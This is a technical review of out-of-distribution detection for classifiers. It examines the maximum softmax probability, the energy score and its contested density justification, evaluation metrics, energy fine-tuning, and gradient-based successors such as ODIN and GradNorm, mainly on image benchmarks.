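# Energy scores and gradient-based successors for detecting unfamiliar inputs: how far gains on image benchmarks carry over to other prediction tasks

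## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. Classifiers need it because they choose from a fixed list of answers for every input, even when none is right. A detection method gives each input a score, and the user sets a threshold beyond which the system withholds its answer or passes the case to a person.

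Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained an image classifier on ten categories of material from the Baltic Sea and then showed it ten categories it had never seen. It was right 96.6% of the time on the known categories. Among the unknown ones, it labelled most bivalve images as gastropods and many stray fibres as copepods, a group of small crustaceans. It gave 28% of all the unknown images a confidence above 0.90, and on two other plankton datasets the figures were 50% and 39%. Trusting every prediction above 0.90 would therefore let many of these mistakes through.

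### From features to a confidence score

A neural classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the input $x$ into features, a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$ that enters the last layer. In ViT-B/16, a common image network, this vector has 768 entries. The last layer then multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write as

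$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one raw number per class. They can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a detection score that marks an input as suspect when it is low, and it remains the standard baseline.

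A small calculation shows where MSP can go wrong. Take three classes and an input with logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top class gets 148.4/152.1, or 0.976. Now take an input with logits 1, −3 and −4. Every logit is four lower, which could mean that the input matches all three classes worse, but the top class again gets 0.976. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. (The energy score, which also comes from the logits, does change when they all fall together.)

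*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out that a classifier's probabilities must sum to one, so they are divided among the known classes even when none fits. In its test on bird photographs, a detector using MSP accepted 16% of the images of unknown species as known. Among unknown images with a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44%. The classifier used features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Stronger features of this sort raised accuracy on the known species but did not eliminate these errors.

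The problem can also start earlier, in the features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and they tested a version of it by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then giving it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a score based on distance in feature space separated dogs from the training classes barely better than guessing. Because the logits are computed from the features, a score based on the logits cannot recover a difference that is missing from the features.

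### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines an OOD distribution more precisely as one with practically all of its probability in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Under this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier trained on pictures of animals.

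Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the classes are familiar but the inputs look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that encounters a bicycle for the first time (semantic shift) or operates at night (covariate shift).

Authors disagree on whether covariate shift alone makes an input OOD. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts known classes with a changed appearance as ID, because the classifier should be able to label them. Zhang and colleagues also count such inputs as ID, including a blurry image of a dog. A detector that flags every blurry dog therefore does well if covariate shift counts as OOD and badly if it doesn't.

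Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found it hard to separate the two by meaning, so they sorted datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" therefore partly means that those detectors did poorly.

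Far-OOD datasets usually differ from the training set in style as well as content, which can make a detector look better at finding new classes than it is. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing methods rely heavily on covariate shift, although they are meant to find new classes. Their performance fell significantly when the test included known classes in an unfamiliar style. A simple model of low-level image statistics, which used no information about the classes, detected the change of style almost perfectly.

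Detection methods also differ in whether they change the model. A post-hoc score, such as MSP, is computed from a trained classifier without changing its weights or predictions. MSP requires only the classifier's outputs. Other methods change the training, for instance by adding a penalty or including auxiliary outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), uses this difference to divide methods for conventional classifiers and puts methods built on large pretrained models in a separate category.

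Comparisons between methods are harder to trust when the methods change how the classifier is trained. Post-hoc scores applied to the same classifier are all tested on the same predictions, with the same mistakes. A method that changes training produces a new classifier with new mistakes, so each such method in effect creates its own test set for error detection, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A method could even look good by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect.

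### Two metrics on ten inputs

Most papers report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID input ranks as more familiar than a random OOD input, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

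Suppose two scores each rank ten inputs, five ID and five OOD, from 1 (most familiar) to 10 (most unfamiliar).

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| OOD inputs | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 |

There are 25 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. Under score A, the four ID inputs ranked 1 to 4 are below all five OOD inputs, which makes 20 correct pairs. The ID input ranked 9 is below only the OOD input ranked 10, which makes one more, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Under score B, each of the five ID inputs is below three OOD inputs and above two, so the AUROC is 15/25, or 0.60, much lower than under score A.

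For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five. With score A, this requires accepting everything up to rank 9, including four of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 80%. With score B, the threshold can be set at rank 7, which lets in only two OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 40% and score B is now the better of the two.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which score is better. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so one badly placed ID input barely affects it, while FPR95 depends on where the last few ID inputs fall. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the energy score for this purpose, compared it with MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, energy had the better FPR95 (35.6% against 48.5%), but MSP had the better AUROC (0.919 against 0.910). The two metrics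 disagreed in the same way with textures.

The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, as did the earlier *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten inputs, their definition gives 20% for score A and 100% for score B, so A is again the better score. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers treat the same class as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

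Neither metric depends on the absolute level of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed printed letters to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 92%, which is absurd as a probability of being right. The AUROC was still 0.85 because the digits tended to score even higher.

### Detection, errors and the predictions people use

A good AUROC for OOD inputs shows that a score detects OOD inputs. Someone running a classifier may care more about whether the score detects wrong predictions, and the final test is whether the predictions people use get better. Much of the literature makes the easy mistake of treating success on one of these as success on the next.

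Jaeger and colleagues show that detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting errors, using a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. If it sees a kind of ape missing from the training set, it may well still answer "ape", and a test that labels the image an outlier then rewards a score for rejecting a correct answer. The same test rewards a score for accepting an error when the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, because the bear is ID. When they compared methods from several research fields on detecting actual errors, the plain softmax baseline did best overall.

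Ambiguous images produce the same conflict. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which one to name. Its low confidence is a fair warning of a possible error, but a false alarm when used to detect OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues found that scores based on the logits barely separated these pictures from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

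*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this by setting out the best possible score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how much likelier the input $x$ is under the OOD source than under the ID source. This ratio does not depend on the classifier's predictions. For selective prediction, where a system answers only when a score is good enough, the best score is the expected loss of the prediction at $x$, which depends on the classifier and on how noisy the labels are. An input can be high on one score and low on the other.

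They then ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images that have about fifty human labels each. Rankings by near-OOD and far-OOD detection agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But both were almost uncorrelated (0.18 and 0.04) with rankings by how well a method found its avoidable errors, meaning the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. The avoidable-error ranking nearly matched the one for selective prediction, with a correlation of 0.96, so OOD detection performance could at best have weakly predicted selective prediction performance there. Shin and Kim similarly report that scores based on distance between features, which were built for OOD detection, are consistently worse than MSP at finding wrong predictions.

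A score can detect OOD inputs well and still make the final result worse, because downstream predictive performance also depends on the threshold, how common OOD inputs are, and what happens to rejected cases. In the plankton study, thresholds that rejected 95% of unknown images also discarded so many known organisms that the estimated abundances were badly off.

### Why the evidence comes from images

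At the start of the field, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech in one paper, and the results varied a good deal by task. The AUROC was 0.95 for detecting product reviews with a film-review classifier, but 0.61 for detecting words from weblogs with a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text. However, the weblogs were unusually close to the tagger's training data.

Images came to dominate this research largely because they were convenient. Earlier work on anomalies for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Reusing existing datasets as OOD inputs made evaluation much easier, and vision had many public datasets to reuse. It also had public pretrained models, and Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet's training set unchanged so that anyone could use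 such a model in their benchmark. Labelled classes were plentiful too. One near-OOD set draws on 980 classes beyond the thousand that an ImageNet classifier knows. These resources allowed Zhang and colleagues to compare nearly 40 methods.

These are good reasons to run experiments on images, but they don't guarantee that the methods that do best on images will also do best elsewhere. A regression model has no classes and no softmax. A hospital table or a sensor reading has no obvious equivalent of a photograph in an unfamiliar style. The reputation of the energy score and the later gradient-based scores rests mostly on image classification. How far do their gains carry over to other prediction tasks? Where a score detects OOD inputs better, do the predictions improve too?

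## The energy score and the limits of its derivation

The energy score uses all of a classifier's logits, whereas MSP is only the top class's probability. Liu and colleagues took the idea from energy-based models, which assign a number, called an energy, to each pairing of an input and a label. The energy is low if the two go together as they did in the training data and high if they don't. Few classifiers are designed as energy-based models, but the softmax formula has the same form as the one these models use to turn energies into probabilities, so one can read a classifier's logits as energies.

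### From the softmax denominator to a score

In an energy-based model with a fixed set of labels, the probability of label $y$ for input $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_k e^{-E(x,k)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the probabilities depend on differences in energy. Softmax with a temperature divides $e^{z_y(x)/T}$ by the sum of the same terms over all classes. The two formulas agree if $E(x,y) = -z_y(x)$, so a large logit means a low energy.

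The denominator doesn't depend on any particular label, only on the input. In physics, minus $T$ times the logarithm of such a sum is the free energy of a system, and Liu and colleagues use the same quantity as their score:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}.$$

Higher energy means a more unfamiliar input. At $T=1$, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes this maximum gap is about 2.3, so the energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit.

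The relation to MSP is exact. Taking the logarithm of the top class's softmax probability at $T=1$ gives

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = z_{\max}(x) - \log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)} = z_{\max}(x) + E(x).$$

MSP is therefore the energy with the largest logit added back. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. Two made-up inputs with three classes show an extreme case:

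| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0 | 0.9996 | 10 | −10.0004 |
| 5, −3, −5 | 0.9996 | 5 | −5.0004 |

Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real data. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave a photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99. The energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. But by the identity above, the largest logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so the largest logit would have separated these two pictures just as well.

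So it isn't obvious that the other logits should count the way they do in the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) writes energy as the largest logit plus a second term, and MSP as the largest logit minus a second term. Among the image networks it compares, energy worked better than MSP for MobileNetV3, and MSP worked better for ResNet-50d. For a Swin Transformer, the largest logit alone beat both.

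### The results that made the score popular

In 2020, the energy score's appeal was that it cost nothing to try. It needs no retraining, no extra data and, at $T=1$, no tuning. Liu and colleagues tested it on a WideResNet, a convolutional image network, against six OOD datasets, and reported these averages:

| Training data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
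| CIFAR-10 | 51.04% | 33.01% | 0.909 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.41% | 73.60% | 0.755 | 0.796 |
| House numbers | 22.52% | 13.83% | 0.963 | 0.972 |

The 18-point fall in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is the figure in the paper's abstract. AUROC on the same data rose by only one point. On Textures, a set of close-up surface patterns, AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852 even though FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%.

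About three quarters of energy's average improvement over MSP on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) came from one of the six test sets. On that set, crops from the LSUN collection of scene photographs, FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five, the gain averaged under two points, and on house numbers energy did slightly worse than MSP. The Mahalanobis score, an older method that measures the distance between an input's features and the average features of each class, reached an FPR95 of 54.04% on CIFAR-100, nearly 20 points better than energy, although it has settings to tune.

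Referees recommended accepting the paper, and the area chair encouraged Liu and colleagues to test more architectures and data other than images. Liu and colleagues also named work beyond image classification as a next step.

### The claim that energy tracks density

Liu and colleagues also argued that the score works because energy, unlike MSP, is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs like $x$ are in the training distribution. If that were true in general, we would expect the score to work about as well on text or sensor readings as on photographs, since nothing in the argument is specific to images.

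The argument comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who noticed that one can use a classifier's logits to define a joint probability of inputs and labels, $p(x,y) = e^{z_y(x)}/Z$. Here $Z$ is a normalising constant, the total of $e^{z_y(x)}$ over all labels and all possible inputs. Summing over the labels leaves a density for the input alone:

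$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z.$$

$Z$ is practically impossible to compute for images, but it is the same for every input, so it can't affect how inputs are ranked. In the version of the energy paper published at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, Liu and colleagues relied on this equation to conclude that energy is "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function".

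The algebra is correct, but it defines $p(x)$ from the logits and doesn't show that this density resembles the one the training data came from. Grathwohl and colleagues noted that adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves an ordinary classifier's predictions unchanged but alters $\log p(x)$, and they trained their own model, JEM, to fit the density as well as the labels. Liu and colleagues applied the formula to classifiers trained on labels alone.

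### What the training loss leaves open

If we add a number $c(x)$, which may vary with the input, to every logit of any trained classifier, its predictions stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, also stays the same, since it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. But the energy changes from $E(x)$ to $E(x) - c(x)$.

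Since $c(x)$ is arbitrary, so is the energy. Choosing $c(x) = 2E(x)$ flips the sign of every energy. In the worked example, this adds about −20 to each logit of the first input and −10 to each logit of the second. The energies become 10 and 5, so the second input now looks more familiar. An AUROC of 0.92 would become 0.08 with no change in any prediction. The loss alone therefore cannot make energy follow the density or any other quantity.

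Morteza and Li (2021) published a version of this objection in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, and Li is also an author of the energy paper. They considered data from several Gaussian clusters, one per class, all equally common and of the same shape. The energy follows the true density exactly if the ideal classifier's logits are written as $-\tfrac12$ times the squared distance to each cluster's centre, measured relative to the cluster's spread. Expanding the square and dropping the term that all classes share gives logits that are linear in $x$, the kind a network's last layer computes from its features. The class probabilities are identical, but the energy no longer matches the density.

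Their simplest case has two clusters on a line, centred at 2 and −2 with variance 1. The point $x=2$ is in the middle of a cluster, and $x=6$ is far outside, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. The distance-based logits give energies of about 0 and 8, so $x=6$ correctly looks unfamiliar. The linear logits, $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$, give energies of about −2 and −10, so $x=6$ wrongly looks far more familiar than $x=2$.

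Actual training does put some limits on the energy. For any classifier at $T=1$, averaging $\log p_k(x) = z_k(x) + E(x)$ over the $K$ classes gives

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x) - \bar z(x),$$

where $\bar z(x)$ is the average logit. The average log-probability depends only on the predictions, and the whole effect of $c(x)$ is in the average logit. In the worked example, both inputs have an average log-probability of about −6, while their average logits are 4 and −1. The entire gap in energy between them comes from the quantity that the loss does not constrain.

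A typical trained network may have little such variation. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum toward zero. The average logit then barely differs between inputs, and energy is nearly a function of the probabilities after all. Its advantage over MSP must in that case come from the losing classes: an input gets a low energy if the classifier gives most of them extremely small probabilities. (The average log-probability also reappears in GradNorm, a later score based on gradients.)

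Liu and colleagues' test of temperature is consistent with this. As $T$ grows, the energy approaches minus the average logit plus a constant that is the same for all inputs, so the ranking of inputs increasingly depends on the average logit. FPR95 got worse when they raised $T$ from 1 to 1000 on CIFAR-10, so the average logit was probably not what made energy useful there.

In a revision of April 2021, some months before Morteza and Li's paper, Liu and colleagues dropped the density equation and argued instead that training with cross-entropy pushes down the energy of ID data overall. Training does lower the energy of examples that the classifier already gets right, which for an accurate classifier is most of them. If a small gradient step acts directly on the logits of a training example with correct class $y$, the energy changes in proportion to $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$. For a classifier that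 gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the change is −0.08 times the step size if the likelier class is correct and +0.72 times the step size if it is wrong.

This is a better argument than the one it replaced, but it concerns only the training inputs. The same weights process OOD inputs, so the energy of those inputs may fall too, and the loss does not measure whether it does. The revision's abstract still describes energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". Later papers kept the claim. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to choose among pretrained models, repeats the equation and the contrast with MSP, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents likelihood as the theoretical basis of energy scores.

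### Whether density would help

Even if energy did follow the density, Grathwohl and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would then detect OOD inputs better. They used the density that JEM learned explicitly to tell CIFAR-10 from four other image sets, and it did worse than the same model's MSP on all four. The density's AUROC was 0.67 against 0.89 for MSP with house numbers as the OOD inputs, and 0.67 against 0.87 with CIFAR-100.

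A referee of the energy paper asked why Liu and colleagues reported much better results with energy than with JEM's log density, since JEM's log density is minus its energy plus a constant and the two must rank inputs identically. On house numbers, an ordinary classifier's energy reached 0.91. The referee considered the point settled after the authors' response. The networks and their training differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But if energy succeeded because it was close to the true density, we would not expect the model trained to learn the density to do worse.

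Other density models can fail more severely. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow, a generative model that computes its density exactly, had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers, meaning that it gave the house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about 95% of pairs.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a mathematical reason for such failures. They prove that ranking inputs by their density is the same as ranking them with an ideal classifier trained to distinguish the training data from uniform random noise. Separating photographs of animals from television static is a very different task from separating them from photographs of house numbers. As the previous section explained, the best score for OOD detection is the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, so the ID density alone is enough only if the OOD inputs are spread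 evenly over all possible inputs.

Morteza and Li nevertheless built a score that follows a density more closely. Their method, GEM, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with one shape shared by all classes, and applies the energy formula to the resulting distances instead of the network's logits. On CIFAR-100, GEM cut FPR95 from energy's 73.60% to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 33.01% to 37.21%, though AUROC improved from 0.919 to 0.932. On both datasets, GEM's results were almost identical to those of the Mahalanobis score, which uses the same distances but keeps only the smallest. The gain on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from using feature distances, and the theoretical improvement of making the score match a density added practically nothing.

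### Removing class offsets

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, adjust the logits in another way. They observe that some classes get systematically larger logits than others, whatever the input. So they average each class's logit over up to 5,000 ID validation images, subtract these averages from the logits of each new input, and then compute the energy as usual.

This adjustment doesn't remove the freedom described above, and Gursoy and Mansard don't present it as doing so. They subtract the same numbers from every input's logits, so if the logits contain a shift $c(x)$ that varies between inputs, the subtraction removes only its average. The adjustment also didn't help by itself in ordinary OOD tests, where the AUROC averaged over four ImageNet networks was 0.813 with it and 0.818 without it. Gursoy and Mansard recommend it only as a component of a larger score.

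TriScore, the larger score, adds two signals. One estimates how small a change in the features would change the classifier's decision, using the gap between the top logit and the other logits and the gradient of that gap. The other measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. TriScore puts all three signals on a common scale and gives more weight to whichever is unusually high for the input.

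On ordinary OOD images, TriScore's mean AUROC was 0.827, and seven of the fifteen existing methods in the comparison did better. It did best on adversarial images, which are ordinary ImageNet pictures with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. Its average AUROC on these was the highest on all four networks, ranging from 0.62 to 0.72, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 for energy. These images still show known classes, so the task is closer to catching errors than to finding new classes, and an attacker who knows about the detector can still get past it. Most of the improvement on adversarial images came from weighting the signals adaptively, which gave an average of 0.66 over the four networks, compared with 0.62 for equal weights and 0.61 for the adjusted energy alone.

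### Training the energy directly

Liu and colleagues also proposed a second use of energy, as a training objective. Energy fine-tuning continues the training of a finished classifier while showing it auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images from outside the training classes. To the usual cross-entropy loss it adds 0.1 times

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big],$$

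where the averages run over the ID training data and the auxiliary outliers. The margin $m_{\text{in}}$ is a ceiling for ID inputs, which incur a penalty only if their energy is above it. The margin $m_{\text{out}}$ is a floor for the outliers, which incur a penalty only if their energy is below it. To open a gap, $m_{\text{in}}$ has to be the lower of the two.

The paper's main text lists candidate values of −3, −5 and −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and of −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. These two lists must be swapped, because the best values in the appendix are $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ for CIFAR-10 (−27 for CIFAR-100) and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$.

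The difference matters to anyone implementing the method. In the pair above, the ID image has an energy of −11.19 and the outlier has −7.11. With the appendix's values for CIFAR-10, the ID image incurs a penalty of $11.81^2$, or about 139, and the outlier incurs $2.11^2$, or about 4.5, so training pushes their energies apart. With the values swapped, both penalties are zero and do not push the energies apart.

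Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference between the two energies, but the energies then kept drifting. One referee doubted that two margins were necessary. Another suggested that the squared penalties help by keeping the energies within bounds.

Fine-tuning supplies the constraint that cross-entropy lacks, because adding $c(x)$ to the logits now changes the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the ideal result would be. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ comes from the ID data rather than from the auxiliary outliers. The energy that minimises the two penalties is then

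$$E^*(x) = q(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-q(x))\,m_{\text{out}}.$$

With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input equally likely to come from either source gets an energy of −14. The ideal class probabilities are the same as those of an ordinary classifier. Because the logits can be shifted freely, a network can in principle reach the ideal energies without losing any accuracy, although the same freedom undermines the density argument.

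Fine-tuned energy therefore ranks inputs as an ideal detector for the auxiliary outliers would, so its ranking depends on the ratio of the ID density to the outliers' density. How well it detects other OOD inputs depends on how much they resemble the outliers used in training.

For outliers, Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web that its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive images. They first removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, took about six minutes on one GPU. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 47.55% after energy fine-tuning and 58.10% with outlier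 exposure. Classification error fell from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. These numbers come from one fine-tuning run per dataset with a fixed random seed, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

Energy fine-tuning lost its lead over outlier exposure when Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two with OpenImages, another large photo collection, as the auxiliary data. All figures are FPR95 for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

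| Test | MSP, no outliers in training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, average of six sets | 51.04% | 8.53% | 3.32% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, average of seven sets | 53.01% | 15.20% | 18.59% |
| The same, house numbers only | 47.87% | 9.58% | 10.39% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 only | 60.43% | 54.05% | 65.60% |

Accuracy was also lower after energy fine-tuning, at 94.13% against 95.06% for outlier exposure. When the training data was CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap was wider (73.47% against 77.19%), though the two methods had nearly equal FPR95. The energy model was fine-tuned for only ten epochs, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

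The CIFAR-100 row matters most because its images are near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Energy fine-tuning greatly improved the detection of house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than plain MSP from a classifier trained without outliers. The formula for $E^*$ may explain this result. A CIFAR-100 image looks much more like a CIFAR-10 image than a typical OpenImages image does, so a detector trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages will tend to accept it.

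Another experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a network with an extra class for the auxiliary outliers. Ideally, the probability of that class ranks inputs in the same order as fine-tuned energy. Using that probability alone as the score gave an FPR95 of 72.00% on CIFAR-100. Using the same network's highest probability for any ordinary class, which also reflects how well the input fits one of the known classes, reduced the FPR95 to 55.16%.

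## Gradient-based successors to the energy score

Energy fine-tuning needs auxiliary outliers and changes the classifier. Most of the methods that followed leave the classifier unchanged and extract extra information from its gradients. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes. The first can be the energy, a single logit or a loss, and the second can be the input, the last layer's weights or the features.

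This section covers six methods: ODIN, GradNorm, GradOrth, GROOD, Gradient Short-Circuit and GReg. GReg uses gradients only during training, while the other five compute a gradient for each test input. The papers that introduced the six methods report their main results only on image classifiers, so they give no direct evidence about text, tables or regression.

### Gradients with respect to the input

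ODIN is older than the energy score. It comes from the 2017 paper *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It works out how each pixel affects the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x)\big).$$

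ODIN then runs the changed image through the classifier and uses the highest softmax probability, computed at a high temperature such as $T=1000$, as the score. The change to the image tends to raise this score more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. ODIN uses the gradient only to prepare the image.

Each test image needs a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to get the gradient, and a second forward pass. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found in *Gradient Short-Circuit* that this takes about three times as long to run as MSP.

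How ODIN compares with energy depends on the network. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) tested both on a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. ODIN was slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 39.12% against 39.70% for energy, but worse on CIFAR-100, with 73.36% against 70.57%. On a DenseNet, another convolutional design, ODIN was about ten points better than energy on CIFAR-100, according to figures in *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023).

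On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that shifting the pixels didn't help, so they set $\epsilon$ to zero. Their ImageNet results for ODIN therefore involve no gradient at all. With $T=1000$ the softmax probabilities are nearly equal, and the highest one is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}(x)-\bar z(x)}{T}\right),$$

so this version of ODIN ranks images almost exactly by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit.

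Another option is to differentiate the energy itself and use the size of the gradient as a score. At $T=1$, the energy's input gradient is

$$\nabla_x E(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x z_k(x),$$

an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. For a confident prediction it is close to minus the gradient of the largest logit. Its norm measures how steeply the energy changes around the image.

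This norm has the same weakness as the energy. Adding $c(x)$ to every logit doesn't affect the training loss, but it changes the gradient by $-\nabla_x c(x)$. The classifier's training therefore doesn't determine whether OOD inputs have larger or smaller norms than ID inputs.

Even an energy that matched the data density perfectly wouldn't give typical inputs a gradient near zero. Some generative models produce samples by moving random noise down the gradient of a learned energy. Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, show that following the gradient alone makes the samples collapse onto the energy's lowest points, where the gradient is zero. The samples match the data distribution only if the model also adds noise at each step.

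For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, the energy's gradient has a length of about 55 at a typical sample and zero at the most likely point. A score that treated small gradients as a sign of familiarity would rate that point as more familiar than almost every sample drawn from the distribution.

### GradNorm and its closed form

Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm, which differentiates with respect to weights instead of pixels. Their idea is that a classifier usually gives an ID input a sharply peaked set of probabilities, far from the uniform distribution in which every class gets $1/K$. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

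$$D(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x) - \log K.$$

This divergence is closely related to the energy. From the identity in the previous section, at $T=1$,

$$D(x) = -E(x) - \bar z(x) - \log K.$$

The divergence is therefore the negative energy minus the average logit. If the average logit barely varies between inputs, the divergence and the negative energy rank them in nearly the same order, so any substantial difference between GradNorm and the energy score must come from GradNorm's later steps.

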